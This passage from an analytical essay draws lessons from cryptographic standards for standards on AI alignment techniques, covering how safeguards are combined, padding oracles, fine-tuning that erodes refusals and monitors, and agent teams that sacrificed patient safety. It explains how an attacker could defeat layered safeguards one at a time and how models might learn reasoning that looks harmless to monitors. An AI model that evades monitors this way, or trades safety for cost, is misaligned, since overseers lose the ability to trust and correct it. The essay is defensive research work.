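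Schneier quotes an analysis by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library. Valsorda notes that several of the NSA's examples use curves of about 256 bits and that the list omits RSA, an older system based on factoring large numbers. The NSA also accepted a combination of a post-quantum algorithm and a 256-bit curve, contrary to its previous advice. Valsorda thinks this suggests the agency wants people to move quickly, using whatever is already widely available.

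These clues fit together, but the NSA may simply have been repeating its existing rules. Matishak and Martin note that none of the algorithms on the list had been approved for US national security systems in the first place, and that the agency did not describe any of them as broken or weakened. Its suggestion that 3,072-bit RSA could serve as a stopgap is somewhat stronger evidence that it trusts RSA at that size for now.

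Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details. He meant "broken" in the cryptographers' sense, which does not require a practical attack. Soghoian collects other views. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

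A weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves is therefore the most plausible guess, but it rests on the wording of one document and an unnamed source. Prince's advice is a cautious planning assumption and does not show that RSA is weak.

Soghoian worries that the uncertainty will frighten organizations into rushing to replace their encryption without enough testing, causing outages. A partial warning may also show attackers where to look without giving defenders enough detail to judge which of their systems are at risk.

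### The dispute over who may know

The government may go further than keeping these methods secret. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. According to the sources, the agency was considering requiring security clearances, limiting what commercial users could do, and claiming the right to see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these measures would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

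*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Axios report that intelligence officials fear China could steal the research and use it to break encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, arguing that encryption is a special case because it matters to national security.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports responsible disclosure when a discovery could threaten systems in use and people need time to respond. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, arguing that this would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, though her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her article in their joint statement and agreed that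 "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

Soghoian went further, telling Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He wants the government to brief academic cryptographers and let them speak, and to make NIST its public representative instead of the NSA. The choice of agency matters because the NSA has two roles, and a weakness that endangers the American systems it protects may also help it read foreign messages. One of Reuters's sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

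A pause would be particularly harmful now, because governments are urging everyone to adopt post-quantum algorithms. Schneier was initially surprised by the NSA's advice, since these algorithms are newer and cryptographers have studied them less. AI models could quickly add to that research, but not while the leading American laboratories have stopped the work. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards could block honest cryptographers, and determined attackers may still get past them.

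The case for a long delay before disclosure is weaker for most attacks on AI safeguards than for attacks on cryptographic algorithms, because replacing an algorithm across the internet takes years, while a company that hosts its own model can change a monitor much sooner. A standard for alignment techniques could require a developer to publish the type of weakness and the results of the repair within, say, 90 days of learning about an attack. Working examples of the attack could stay confidential for longer if they would help someone cause serious harm, provided that outside reviewers could test them against the repaired product. Models with published weights would need a separate rule, because waiting 90 days would not fix the copies already in use.

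## Failures that appear when sound parts are combined

The argument's fourth premise is that strong methods stay strong when developers combine them. Cryptographers found that this does not always hold, even when each part is secure by its own definition. They have since proved theorems about when certain combinations are safe. AI researchers have tested combinations of safeguards but have no comparable theorems.

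### Three ways to combine encryption with authentication

Encryption hides a message but does not stop anyone from altering it. With a stream cipher, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted message, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can change the amount without the key. To detect changes, the sender adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and a second secret key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the result doesn't match the tag that was sent.

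Early designers disagreed about the order of the two steps. Mukhopadhyay, in the lecture slides *Authentication and Encryption*, compares three internet protocols that each chose a different one:

| Method | What the sender does | Used in | Safe with any sound parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt-then-MAC | Encrypts the message, then computes the tag from the encrypted text | IPsec | Yes |
| MAC-then-encrypt | Computes the tag from the message, then encrypts both | SSL, the predecessor of TLS | No |
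| Encrypt-and-MAC | Encrypts the message and sends a tag computed from the original | SSH | No |

Bellare and Namprempre analysed all three ways of combining encryption with a message authentication code (MAC) in *Authenticated Encryption* (2000). Encrypt-then-MAC always works if the encryption is secure against an attacker who can choose messages and nobody can forge the MAC. The receiver checks the tag before decrypting. An attacker who alters the encrypted text cannot produce a matching tag, so the receiver rejects every altered message and the attacker learns nothing from the rejection.

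Encrypt-and-MAC can leak information because a MAC has to be hard to forge but doesn't have to hide the message. Many MACs give the same message the same tag every time, so an eavesdropper could see when the sender repeats a message. SSH avoids this leak by computing the tag from a message counter as well as the message.

In *The order of encryption and authentication for protecting communications*, Krawczyk (2001) proved that a protocol meant to work with any secure encryption and any secure MAC must encrypt first. His counterexample to SSL's order uses an encryption scheme with perfect secrecy. This scheme writes each 0 in the message as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then hides the result with random bits. The receiver rejects any message that contains the pair 11.

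Suppose an attacker flips both bits of one pair in the encrypted text. If the original bit was 0, the pair becomes 11 and the receiver rejects the message. If it was 1, the pair changes from 01 to 10 or from 10 to 01. Both mean 1, so the message and its tag are unchanged and the receiver accepts. The attacker learns one bit by watching the receiver's reaction, and could recover a whole password if the user keeps sending it.

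No real product encoded messages this way. Krawczyk also proved that SSL's order was safe with the kinds of encryption SSL used, including a common method called cipher block chaining (CBC). But his analysis left out a practical detail.

### The padding oracle

A cipher such as AES works on 16-byte blocks, so a sender using CBC adds filler bytes, called padding, to complete the last block. SSL and early versions of TLS computed the tag, added the padding and then encrypted everything. The receiver had to decrypt the message and check the padding before it could check the tag. It could therefore reject an altered message for bad padding or for a bad tag.

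In 2002 the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker who can tell these two rejections apart can decrypt messages. In CBC, changing a byte in one encrypted block changes the corresponding byte of the next decrypted block in a predictable way. The attacker tries up to 256 changes per byte until the padding is valid, then works out the original byte. Cryptographers call a system that reveals whether padding is valid a padding oracle.

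Giving both failures the same error message did not fully fix the problem. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, skipped the message authentication code (MAC) check when the padding was bad, so it rejected those messages slightly sooner. Researchers used the time difference to recover an email password from an encrypted connection, and OpenSSL issued a warning in February 2003. Stiglic (2003) pointed out in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, a mailing-list discussion of that warning, that the specification computed the MAC before encrypting and that this order was not secure in general.

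The cipher was sound, and the attacker never learned its key. Krawczyk's proof was also correct, but it covered a system without padding, in which an attacker could see only whether the receiver accepted a message.

Mistakes are still possible when encrypting first. The theorem from 2000 treats any random starting value as part of the encrypted text, but engineers often handle that value separately. In *Reconsidering Generic Composition*, Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre found that an international standard for encrypt-then-MAC had left the starting value out of the tag, so an attacker could change it, and with it the start of the message, without detection.

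Cryptographers responded by standardizing whole combinations. NIST approved two, CCM and GCM, that each specify both encryption and authentication. CCM computes its authentication tag before encrypting, and a proof shows that this exact design is safe. TLS 1.3, the current version, accepts only combinations of this type and initially defined five.

### Universal composability

Proving every combination secure separately would take a lot of work. In 2000 the cryptographer Ran Canetti proposed universal composability, a definition of security strong enough that a part that meets it stays secure inside any larger system, under stated assumptions.

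The definition compares a real protocol with an imaginary service that does the same job perfectly. For a secure channel, the ideal service $F$ takes a message from the sender and hands it to the receiver, and an attacker learns only its length. The real protocol $\pi$ is secure if nobody can tell the two apart. More exactly, for every attacker $A$ on the real protocol there must be a simulator $S$, an attacker on the ideal service, such that for every outside program $Z$:

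$$\big|\Pr[Z \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ with } \pi, A] - \Pr[Z \text{ outputs } 1 \text{ with } F, S]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

The program $Z$, called the environment, supplies the inputs, reads the outputs and communicates with the attacker throughout. It represents everything else that might be running.

Canetti's composition theorem lets engineers design a large system as if it used the ideal service $F$, then substitute the real protocol $\pi$ without a noticeable loss of security. If an observer could notice the substitution, the observer and the rest of the system would together form an environment that distinguishes $\pi$ from $F$, which the definition rules out. At worst, the errors add up, so a million substitutions with $\varepsilon = 2^{-80}$ each give a total error of at most about $2^{-60}$.

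The theorem has several conditions. The ideal service must include everything a real attacker can observe, so a proof that ignores timing does not rule out a timing attack. Protocols that share a secret key need a joint analysis. Many tasks also require some trusted starting point, such as a public random string. Meeting the definition can also make a protocol impractical, as with Canetti's original construction of a secure channel, which used each public key only once.

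An equivalent theorem for alignment would need an ideal version of refusal training, but researchers have no exact definition of a harmful answer. It would also need the techniques to be separate. A monitor outside the model is reasonably separate, but two techniques that train the same model change the same weights.

### Machine-learning defences that interfere with each other

Researchers have studied such interference most thoroughly in classifiers. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defences against one risk affect others. For example, adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist deliberately altered inputs, but also makes it easier to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The survey attributes such effects to changes in how much a model overfits or memorizes its training data.

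Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, reviewed what happens when developers apply two defences together. The conflicts include:

| Defence | Combined with | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking, which plants a hidden pattern to prove ownership | Adversarial training or differential privacy | Training suppresses the pattern |
| Fingerprinting, which identifies a copied model by its errors on altered inputs | Adversarial training | The model no longer makes some of those errors |
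| Adversarial training | Fairness between groups | One pushes the classifier's decision boundary away from the training examples, the other brings it closer |
| Differential privacy | Fairness between groups | Accuracy falls unevenly across groups |
| Removing suspicious training data | Fairness between groups | The filter may discard unusual records from minorities |

Some of these conflicts disappear when researchers redesign the defences to work together. Other pairs of defences reinforce each other. Differential privacy, for instance, limits the influence of any one record, which also weakens some attempts to poison the training data.

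The team traced conflicts to two causes. A later defence may remove a weakness that an earlier one relies on, as when adversarial training removes the backdoor that serves as a watermark, or it may overwrite the earlier defence's changes. The team turned these causes into a short checklist for predicting whether a combination will work. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on combinations that work and on those that don't) was 90% on eight combinations from earlier research and 86% on 30 new ones. The usual rule, which accepts any two defences applied at different stages of development, scored 40% and 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

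The new tests used small image classifiers, so the checklist may not work as well for language models. It also doesn't account for any loss in the model's usefulness. But it is easy to apply and could help developers choose which combinations to test first.

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) took 32 language models that had a defence against harmful content, bias or privacy leaks, and measured the risks that the defence did not target. Of 166 comparisons, 128 showed a statistically significant change. The untargeted risk rose in 83 of these and fell in 45.

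The team trained 18 of these models itself, applying six defences to three base models. Changes in those 18 were split almost evenly, with 42 increases and 37 decreases. In 14 models that other researchers had released, increases outnumbered decreases by 41 to 8. The results also depended on the base model. One preference-training method made a small Llama model's privacy judgments 28% worse by the team's measure, but slightly improved those of a larger Llama model and a Gemma model.

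A weak test could miss the damage. One model with a safety defence answered direct requests for private information no more often than before, but an attack designed to extract email addresses succeeded 60% more often.

Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in 166 tests, so the interactions are real for these models, though some of the significant changes were only 1% or 2%. The five runs behind each comparison varied the sampling of answers but not the training, so retraining could give a different pattern. Meng and colleagues checked whether ordinary extra training explained four of the increases. Training on maths problems reversed two of them and produced smaller increases in the other two, so the defences themselves probably contributed.

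### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model, which means training it further on examples from their own work. In 2023 researchers found that this could weaken refusals even when the examples were harmless. In their experiment, described by Fraser and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model gave more harmful answers after training on general questions and instructions. Screening the training data for dangerous material would not have prevented this, because the data contained none.

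Fraser and colleagues saw a substantial increase in every combination of two models and two datasets they tested. Training a model on its own answers to the same questions did much less damage, which suggests that the new content caused most of the problem, not the mechanics of training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school maths problems weakened refusals in two other models, though less than training on harmful examples did. Its method, which protects the internal features involved in refusing, preserved much more of the safety training.

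Monitors can degrade in the same way. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) reports that after safety classifiers were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, the overall success rate of attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

Later work suggests that the loss of safety from fine-tuning can be temporary. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers and measured safety after each of five passes through the data. Harmful answers usually increased at first and then declined. By the end, two models with 8 billion parameters were about as safe as at the start, one with 4 billion was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

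The team also found that some models trained to answer multiple-choice questions replied to harmful requests with a single letter, and that the judge model wrongly labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Some of the reported drops in safety may therefore be drops in ability. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found that seven of the medical models had fewer violations, with no significant difference overall.

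Fine-tuning can do serious damage, little damage or none, and nobody can yet predict which from the training recipe alone. This is another reason for a certificate to lapse when anyone retrains the model.

### Agents that act less safely in teams

Safety can also decline without any change to a model's weights. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, one agent managed the project and divided it among the other eight, which worked as programmers.

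In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

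Teams of agents usually sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and at most 5 for two less capable ones. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on one task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would do elsewhere.

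The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the psychological effect in which each bystander expects someone else to help. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these behaviours. The explanation fitted the news task less well.

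Having agents review each other's work did not consistently help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. The best remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. This brought teams close to the single agent's level in nearly every case, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind on the news task. A similar arrangement worked for teams writing consulting proposals.

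The experiment used only Anthropic's models, and the researchers chose tasks in which earlier work had found a gap, so it does not show how common such gaps are. The single agent's choice was only a benchmark, since people may disagree about how to balance safety against cost. Still, a standard that tested only individual agents would have missed a very large difference in the sepsis task.

### How much protection layers add

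Suppose a product combines refusal training, an input monitor and an output monitor, and each misses 5% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, all three miss

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 = 0.0125\%$$

of requests, or 125 in a million. If all three miss exactly the same requests, the total is 5%, or 50,000 in a million, and the second and third layers add nothing.

A small overlap is enough to spoil the favourable result. Let each safeguard have miss rate $m$, and suppose that a fraction $c$ of harmful requests gets past all three because of a shared blind spot, such as a rare language. If errors on all other requests are independent, the combined miss rate is

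$$c + (1-c)\left(\frac{m-c}{1-c}\right)^3$$

With $m = 5\%$ and $c = 1\%$, this is about 1.01%, roughly 80 times the independent figure. Even with a blind spot of 0.1%, it is about nine times the independent figure.

Safeguards with similar training are unlikely to fail independently. When Chang and colleagues gave models the same safety training, the models tended to fail on the same jailbreaks, even when their pre-training differed. Two monitors trained on the same examples of harm could easily miss the same kinds of harm too.

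*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers often favour techniques that fail differently from existing ones, even if they fail more often. In the example, replacing one of the three safeguards with a much weaker one that misses 20% of requests, but whose errors are independent of the others, reduces the combined miss rate from 1.01% to about 0.23%. However, different safeguards also tend to block different harmless requests, so if each wrongly blocks 1%, three together could block almost 3%.

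These figures describe ordinary requests, not a deliberate attack. If the safeguards' errors are independent, random attempts would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. But if the product reveals which safeguard blocked a request, an attacker may be able to work on each one separately, which in the best case takes about 20 tries per safeguard, or 60 in total. This resembles the padding oracle, where the attacker learned more from the reason for a rejection than from the rejection itself.

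### Requirements for a combination without a theorem

A standard could approve a few complete combinations, as TLS 1.3 does, instead of letting developers mix approved parts. Ten approved techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and varying the order of training or the base model adds more combinations. Testing all of them for every new model would be impractical. Each approval would name the exact model, safeguards, settings and order of training.

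Testers would run all the safeguards on the same harmful requests and report how often they all failed together, because separate miss rates cannot show whether the safeguards miss the same requests. To show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 0.0125%, they would need about 24,000 independent requests with no joint failures. They would also need skilled attackers to target the whole product. Users should get the same refusal, after a similar delay, whichever safeguard blocked their request.

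The tests should cover risks that the safeguards do not target, including privacy leaks and wrongly refused requests, and should use strong attacks as well as direct questions. Existing software includes *Amulet* (2025), a library for testing how machine-learning defences affect other risks, and *SafeTune* (2026), which helps developers audit and repair fine-tuned language models using several safety benchmarks. Each new round of tests after fine-tuning should also check that the model still gives coherent answers.

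For teams of agents, the approval would also specify each agent's role and authority. Srinivasan and colleagues' results support requiring a safety lead and a written specification, but a standard should treat these as a starting point and require tests of the whole team. Changing the number of agents or how they divide the work would count as a new combination.

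## Implementation errors and interfaces designed to prevent them

A company that uses a standard cipher still has to choose or write the code for it, create a key, pick settings and decide which data to encrypt. A mistake in any step can expose the data even if nobody finds a weakness in the cipher. The fourth premise requires that strong methods also remain effective when put into use.

### Where cryptographic software fails

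*Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014) classified 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities that a public database recorded between January 2011 and May 2014. Only seven were in the code for primitives, and 39 were in protocol code, such as TLS libraries. The remaining 223, or 83%, were in applications whose programmers had misused a library or not encrypted the data at all.

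| Mistake | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Sending, storing or logging secret data without encryption | 79 |
| Failing to check properly that a server is the one it claims to be | 42 |
| Using a weak or outdated cipher | 37 |
| Faulty logic in checking identities or signatures | 32 |
| Writing the key into the program | 26 |
| Using random numbers that an attacker could predict | 25 |
| Other | 28 |

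No better cipher could have prevented the most common mistake, because those programmers never used one.

A mistake in a library affects every product built on it. In Apple's TLS code, someone apparently duplicated one line by accident. The extra line made iPhones and Macs skip a check on the server's signature, so an attacker could impersonate a website. The error lasted more than a year, and a similar flaw in GnuTLS, an open-source library, lasted more than ten years.

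Lazar's team counted only flaws that the database labelled as cryptographic, which left out ordinary programming mistakes in cryptographic libraries. *You Really Shouldn’t Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) included those mistakes in a study of 312 vulnerabilities in eight libraries. Only 27.2% were cryptographic, while 37.2% were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. The median vulnerability was open to attack for 4.18 years before a fix appeared.

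*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), a later study by the same researchers, attributes 27.5% of library vulnerabilities to cryptographic design or implementation and 19.4% to side channels (unintended clues such as the time a calculation takes). Memory errors caused or worsened 48.4% of the flaws in libraries written in C and C++, languages that leave much of the memory management to the programmer. Both studies found that more complex libraries tended to have more vulnerabilities.

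### An unsafe default in Android apps

Egele, Brumley and colleagues wrote a program that checked Android apps against six basic rules, such as never using a fixed key (*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, 2013). Of 11,748 apps that used cryptography, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one rule.

The most common violation came largely from the library's default. A programmer encrypting a long message must specify how to apply the cipher to successive blocks. If the programmer specified only "AES", the standard Android library defaulted to electronic codebook mode (ECB), which encrypts every block separately. Identical blocks give identical output, so an eavesdropper can see where a message repeats. This default gave 5,656 apps ECB, and another 2,000 requested it by name.

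A safer default would have protected thousands of apps with almost no extra work from their programmers, but most apps would still have had at least one violation. 3,033 apps broke only the ECB rule, so if nobody had used ECB, the share of apps with a violation would have fallen from 88% to 62%. Another 3,644 apps contained a fixed key, which anyone who downloaded the app could extract.

The programmers of Google's AdMob advertising library correctly kept the encryption library's default, which picks a random starting value for each message, but they wrote the key into the code. Over two years, the developer of one password manager moved from ECB to a better mode with a fixed starting value, then made that value random but took it from a generator unsuited to cryptography.

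An app that breaks a rule is not always exploitable. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a study with a different checking tool, in which researchers examined 28 flagged apps by hand and found 14 vulnerable to attack. Some of those attacks worked only if the attacker already had special privileges on the phone. The 88% figure therefore measures poor practice and overstates the share of apps that an attacker could exploit.

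### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the most famous bug in a cryptographic library, was a missing length check in OpenSSL, not a flaw in a cipher. TLS has an optional feature called Heartbeat, which one computer uses to check that another is still connected. It sends a short message and states the message's length, and the other computer sends the same message back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was true, so an attacker could send almost nothing and claim to have sent 64 kilobytes. OpenSSL would then fill the rest of the reply with whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key.

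*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten et al.) estimates that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable to the bug. At least 44 of the top 100 sites were vulnerable. The OpenSSL project had released the faulty code in March 2012, two years before anyone disclosed the bug. The fix was a simple check that discarded any request whose stated length was too large.

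An attacker who can read the server's memory does not need to break AES, because the server has already decrypted the data. A private key stolen from that memory may also let the attacker impersonate the site later.

### What product validation catches and misses

The United States and Canada run a joint programme to test cryptographic modules, self-contained pieces of hardware or software that carry out cryptography. Accredited laboratories do the testing, and US federal agencies must use modules that have passed. A 2011 NIST handout, *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, reported that 61% of the modules companies submitted had security flaws, which the companies corrected during testing. A companion NIST handout gave a figure of 8% for implementations of individual algorithms. Companies evidently found it much easier to write a correct cipher than a secure module around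 it.

These tests cover only what is inside the module's boundary. OpenSSL's module had passed validation in 2012, and Heartbleed was in a different part of the library. Minnoch (2014), who worked for the laboratory that had tested the module, explained in *OpenSSL Heartbleed Bug and FIPS* that a product could contain the validated module and still be vulnerable. Most vulnerabilities found since version 3.0.0 came out in 2021 have also not affected the validated module. OpenSSL's list, *CVEs and the FIPS provider*, covers 87 of them, of which nine affect the module and one might.

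Testers can also miss a flaw inside the boundary. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a timing leak in the signature code of Infineon security chips. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The attack requires expensive equipment and a few minutes of physical access to the chip. Roche therefore advised owners of affected login keys to keep using them, since they still protect against fake websites.

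Validation can delay repairs too. In 2016, federal agencies could not lawfully use the much improved OpenSSL 1.1 because it had not been validated, according to Route Fifty's *Getting government approval of a more secure OpenSSL* (2016). *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis et al., 2025) still described validation as heavily manual and too slow for the industry. NIST and several companies are trying to automate parts of it. In 2026 the newest validated version of OpenSSL's module was 3.1.2, although the project had fixed a timing leak in its signature code in version 3.1.8. OpenSSL advised users of the validated module not to make the affected signatures where an attacker might be working in the same data centre.

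The same conflict would be worse for AI models, because a certificate for refusal training would have to lapse whenever the developer retrained the model. Developers would therefore have to leave known weaknesses unrepaired to keep their certificates. A standards body could reduce this problem by provisionally approving repairs that pass automated tests, with a full examination to follow. The certificate should also list for customers what the testers left out, which might include the software that carries out the model's commands.

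### Mistakes in AI training

AI developers have made mistakes that resemble a misplaced line in a cryptographic library. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to continue a piece of text in a positive tone. A reward model gave each continuation a score $r$. The researchers subtracted a penalty $D$ for moving too far from the original model's natural style, so the training algorithm was supposed to maximise

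$$r - \beta D$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. While reorganizing the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also changed the sign of the penalty, and the combined effect was to maximise

$$-r - \beta D$$

The model therefore learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told human judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The team was asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

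The reward model had learned the judges' preferences and the formula was sound, but the code was wrong, as with Heartbleed. The team was fortunate that the result was obvious. The researchers might not have noticed a bug that reversed the reward for only one rare kind of request. OpenAI suggested something like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. An automated check might work better at night. Before each run, the training code could process a few pairs of plainly good and bad answers and stop if a bad one earned the higher reward.

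Developers describe later mistakes in system cards, the reports they publish about new models. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it had accidentally left out of training a dataset meant to teach the model not to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives to a model. Early versions of the model followed such instructions too readily, and Anthropic largely corrected this before release. A simple safeguard would be to compare the list of planned datasets with a log of the files the training program actually read.

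System cards from 2026 report a different mistake, in which the graders that scored a model's answers during training could also see its private reasoning. If graders reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning regardless of what it does next, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less useful. Developers could test for this leak by planting a unique phrase in some of the reasoning and checking that it never reaches a grader.

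### A defence that improved under attack

Errors in test code can be more misleading than errors in training, because they make a weak method look strong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated such an error in the evaluation of a defence for image classifiers that had appeared at a leading security conference. The classifier labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When he ran the designers' own attack on some of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, but after he changed one character in the evaluation code, accuracy under attack fell to about 5%.

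An attack that makes a classifier more accurate has failed, so its result is not evidence of how well the defence works. The designers nonetheless had an explanation for the rise, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. A standard test could automatically reject any result in which a system does better under attack than without it. It could also require testers to run their attack on an undefended model first, to confirm that the attack works.

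Reviewers who read only the paper would often miss such errors. In the Security Cryptography Whatever interview *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025), Carlini said that many machine learning papers justify a method with complicated mathematics and then implement something almost entirely different. He sometimes finds it more useful to ignore the explanation and read the code. A body certifying alignment techniques would therefore need the code for both the technique and its tests.

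Durumeric and colleagues made an error when they tested websites for Heartbleed. Their scanner marked every site as safe by default, so a site whose test timed out still counted as safe. They estimated that the scanner wrongly cleared 6.5% to 10.5% of the servers it examined, and they reported the error and corrected for it where they could. Marking each site as "unknown" by default would have prevented the error. The same default would help in AI testing, where a reply should never count as safe because the judge model crashed or returned an unreadable answer.

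### Encryption that tolerates a repeated number

Cryptographers have designed algorithms and programming interfaces under which ordinary mistakes do little harm, a property they call misuse resistance. The best-known example deals with accidental reuse of a nonce, a number that a sender must use only once with a given key.

The combined mode GCM uses AES as a stream cipher. It turns the key and the nonce into a stream of bits, $S$, and combines this with the message $M$, an operation written $M \oplus S$. If the sender encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, both use the same stream, and anyone who combines the two encrypted texts can cancel it out:

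$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (M_1 \oplus S) \oplus (M_2 \oplus S) = M_1 \oplus M_2$$

An eavesdropper who knows one message can work out the other, at least up to the length of the shorter one. Repeating the nonce also damages authentication. GCM hides part of each authentication tag with a mask that depends on the nonce, so the two masks cancel in the same way. This leaves an equation for a secret value that GCM uses in every tag. An attacker who solves it can forge messages.

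Nobody repeats a nonce on purpose. A device might count upwards from zero and start again after a power cut, or an engineer might copy a running virtual machine so that two machines continue from the same number. Random nonces are safer, but two can still match by chance. With 96-bit nonces, the probability of a match among $q$ messages is about

$$\frac{q^2}{2^{97}}$$

NIST allows at most $2^{32}$ messages, or about four billion, under one key when nonces are random. At that limit, the probability that a nonce repeats is roughly one in nine billion.

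In 2006 Rogaway and Shrimpton proposed a design that makes repetition much less dangerous. AES-GCM-SIV, which became a published internet specification in 2019, applies it in three steps:

1. The sender computes a tag from the key, the nonce and the entire message.
2. The sender uses that tag, instead of the nonce alone, to start the stream of bits that encrypts the message.
3. The receiver decrypts the message, computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two tags differ.

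Two different messages now almost certainly have different tags and therefore different streams, even if the sender repeats the nonce. An eavesdropper learns only whether the sender encrypted exactly the same message twice. Like CCM, this design computes the tag first, but it has its own proof of security.

This protection makes encryption slower because the sender must go through the whole message twice, first to compute the tag and then to encrypt it. The sender cannot transmit the first encrypted byte until it has the last byte of the message, so the mode does not suit a long live stream unless the sender divides it into pieces. Security also declines slowly if a sender repeats one nonce a very large number of times.

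### Libraries with fewer choices

A library can also prevent mistakes by leaving programmers fewer decisions. Lazar and colleagues give the example of Keyczar, whose encryption interface has two operations, encrypt and decrypt. Keyczar chooses the cipher and its settings, adds authentication automatically and reads keys from separate files, so programmers have no reason to put keys in their code. Designers can also make mistakes less likely through the design of the primitive itself. The signature scheme Ed25519 has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secret data, which makes it much easier for programmers to avoid certain side channels.

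*Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar et al., 2017) tested whether simpler libraries help. In the study, 256 Python programmers recruited through GitHub each attempted common encryption tasks with one of five libraries, some of which were designed for simplicity. The simpler libraries prevented programmers from choosing insecure settings. But some lacked clear documentation, examples or features such as secure key storage, and their users often struggled to produce code that worked or was secure.

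Good documentation and examples helped participants write working programs even with complicated libraries, but did not make those programs more secure. In about 20% of the tasks that participants completed with working code, they believed the code was secure when it was not. Programmers who think their code is secure are unlikely to look for help, so an automatic warning may reach more of them than a manual.

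Egele and colleagues proposed such warnings for dangerous settings. They also considered requiring programmers to name an encryption mode in every request. They preferred safer defaults but recognised that changing a default can break existing software. For example, a program that relies on the old mode may be unable to read data it encrypted earlier.

### Safer defaults in model interfaces

Businesses usually connect their software to an AI model through an application programming interface (API). The API's designer could apply the lesson of ECB by making the safe settings the default. Unless the customer chose otherwise, monitoring would be on, and an agent could read files but not delete them and would stop after using a fixed amount of time or money. For the riskiest choices, the designer could follow the stricter proposal and prevent an agent from starting until the customer had listed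 the actions it may take.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because an AI model's customer may be the attacker, whereas a programmer who uses an encryption library normally wants the data to be secure. A default that anyone can switch off protects careless customers but doesn't stop malicious ones, so providers would need to make some settings compulsory and check who is asking to change others.

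### Trusted commands and untrusted text

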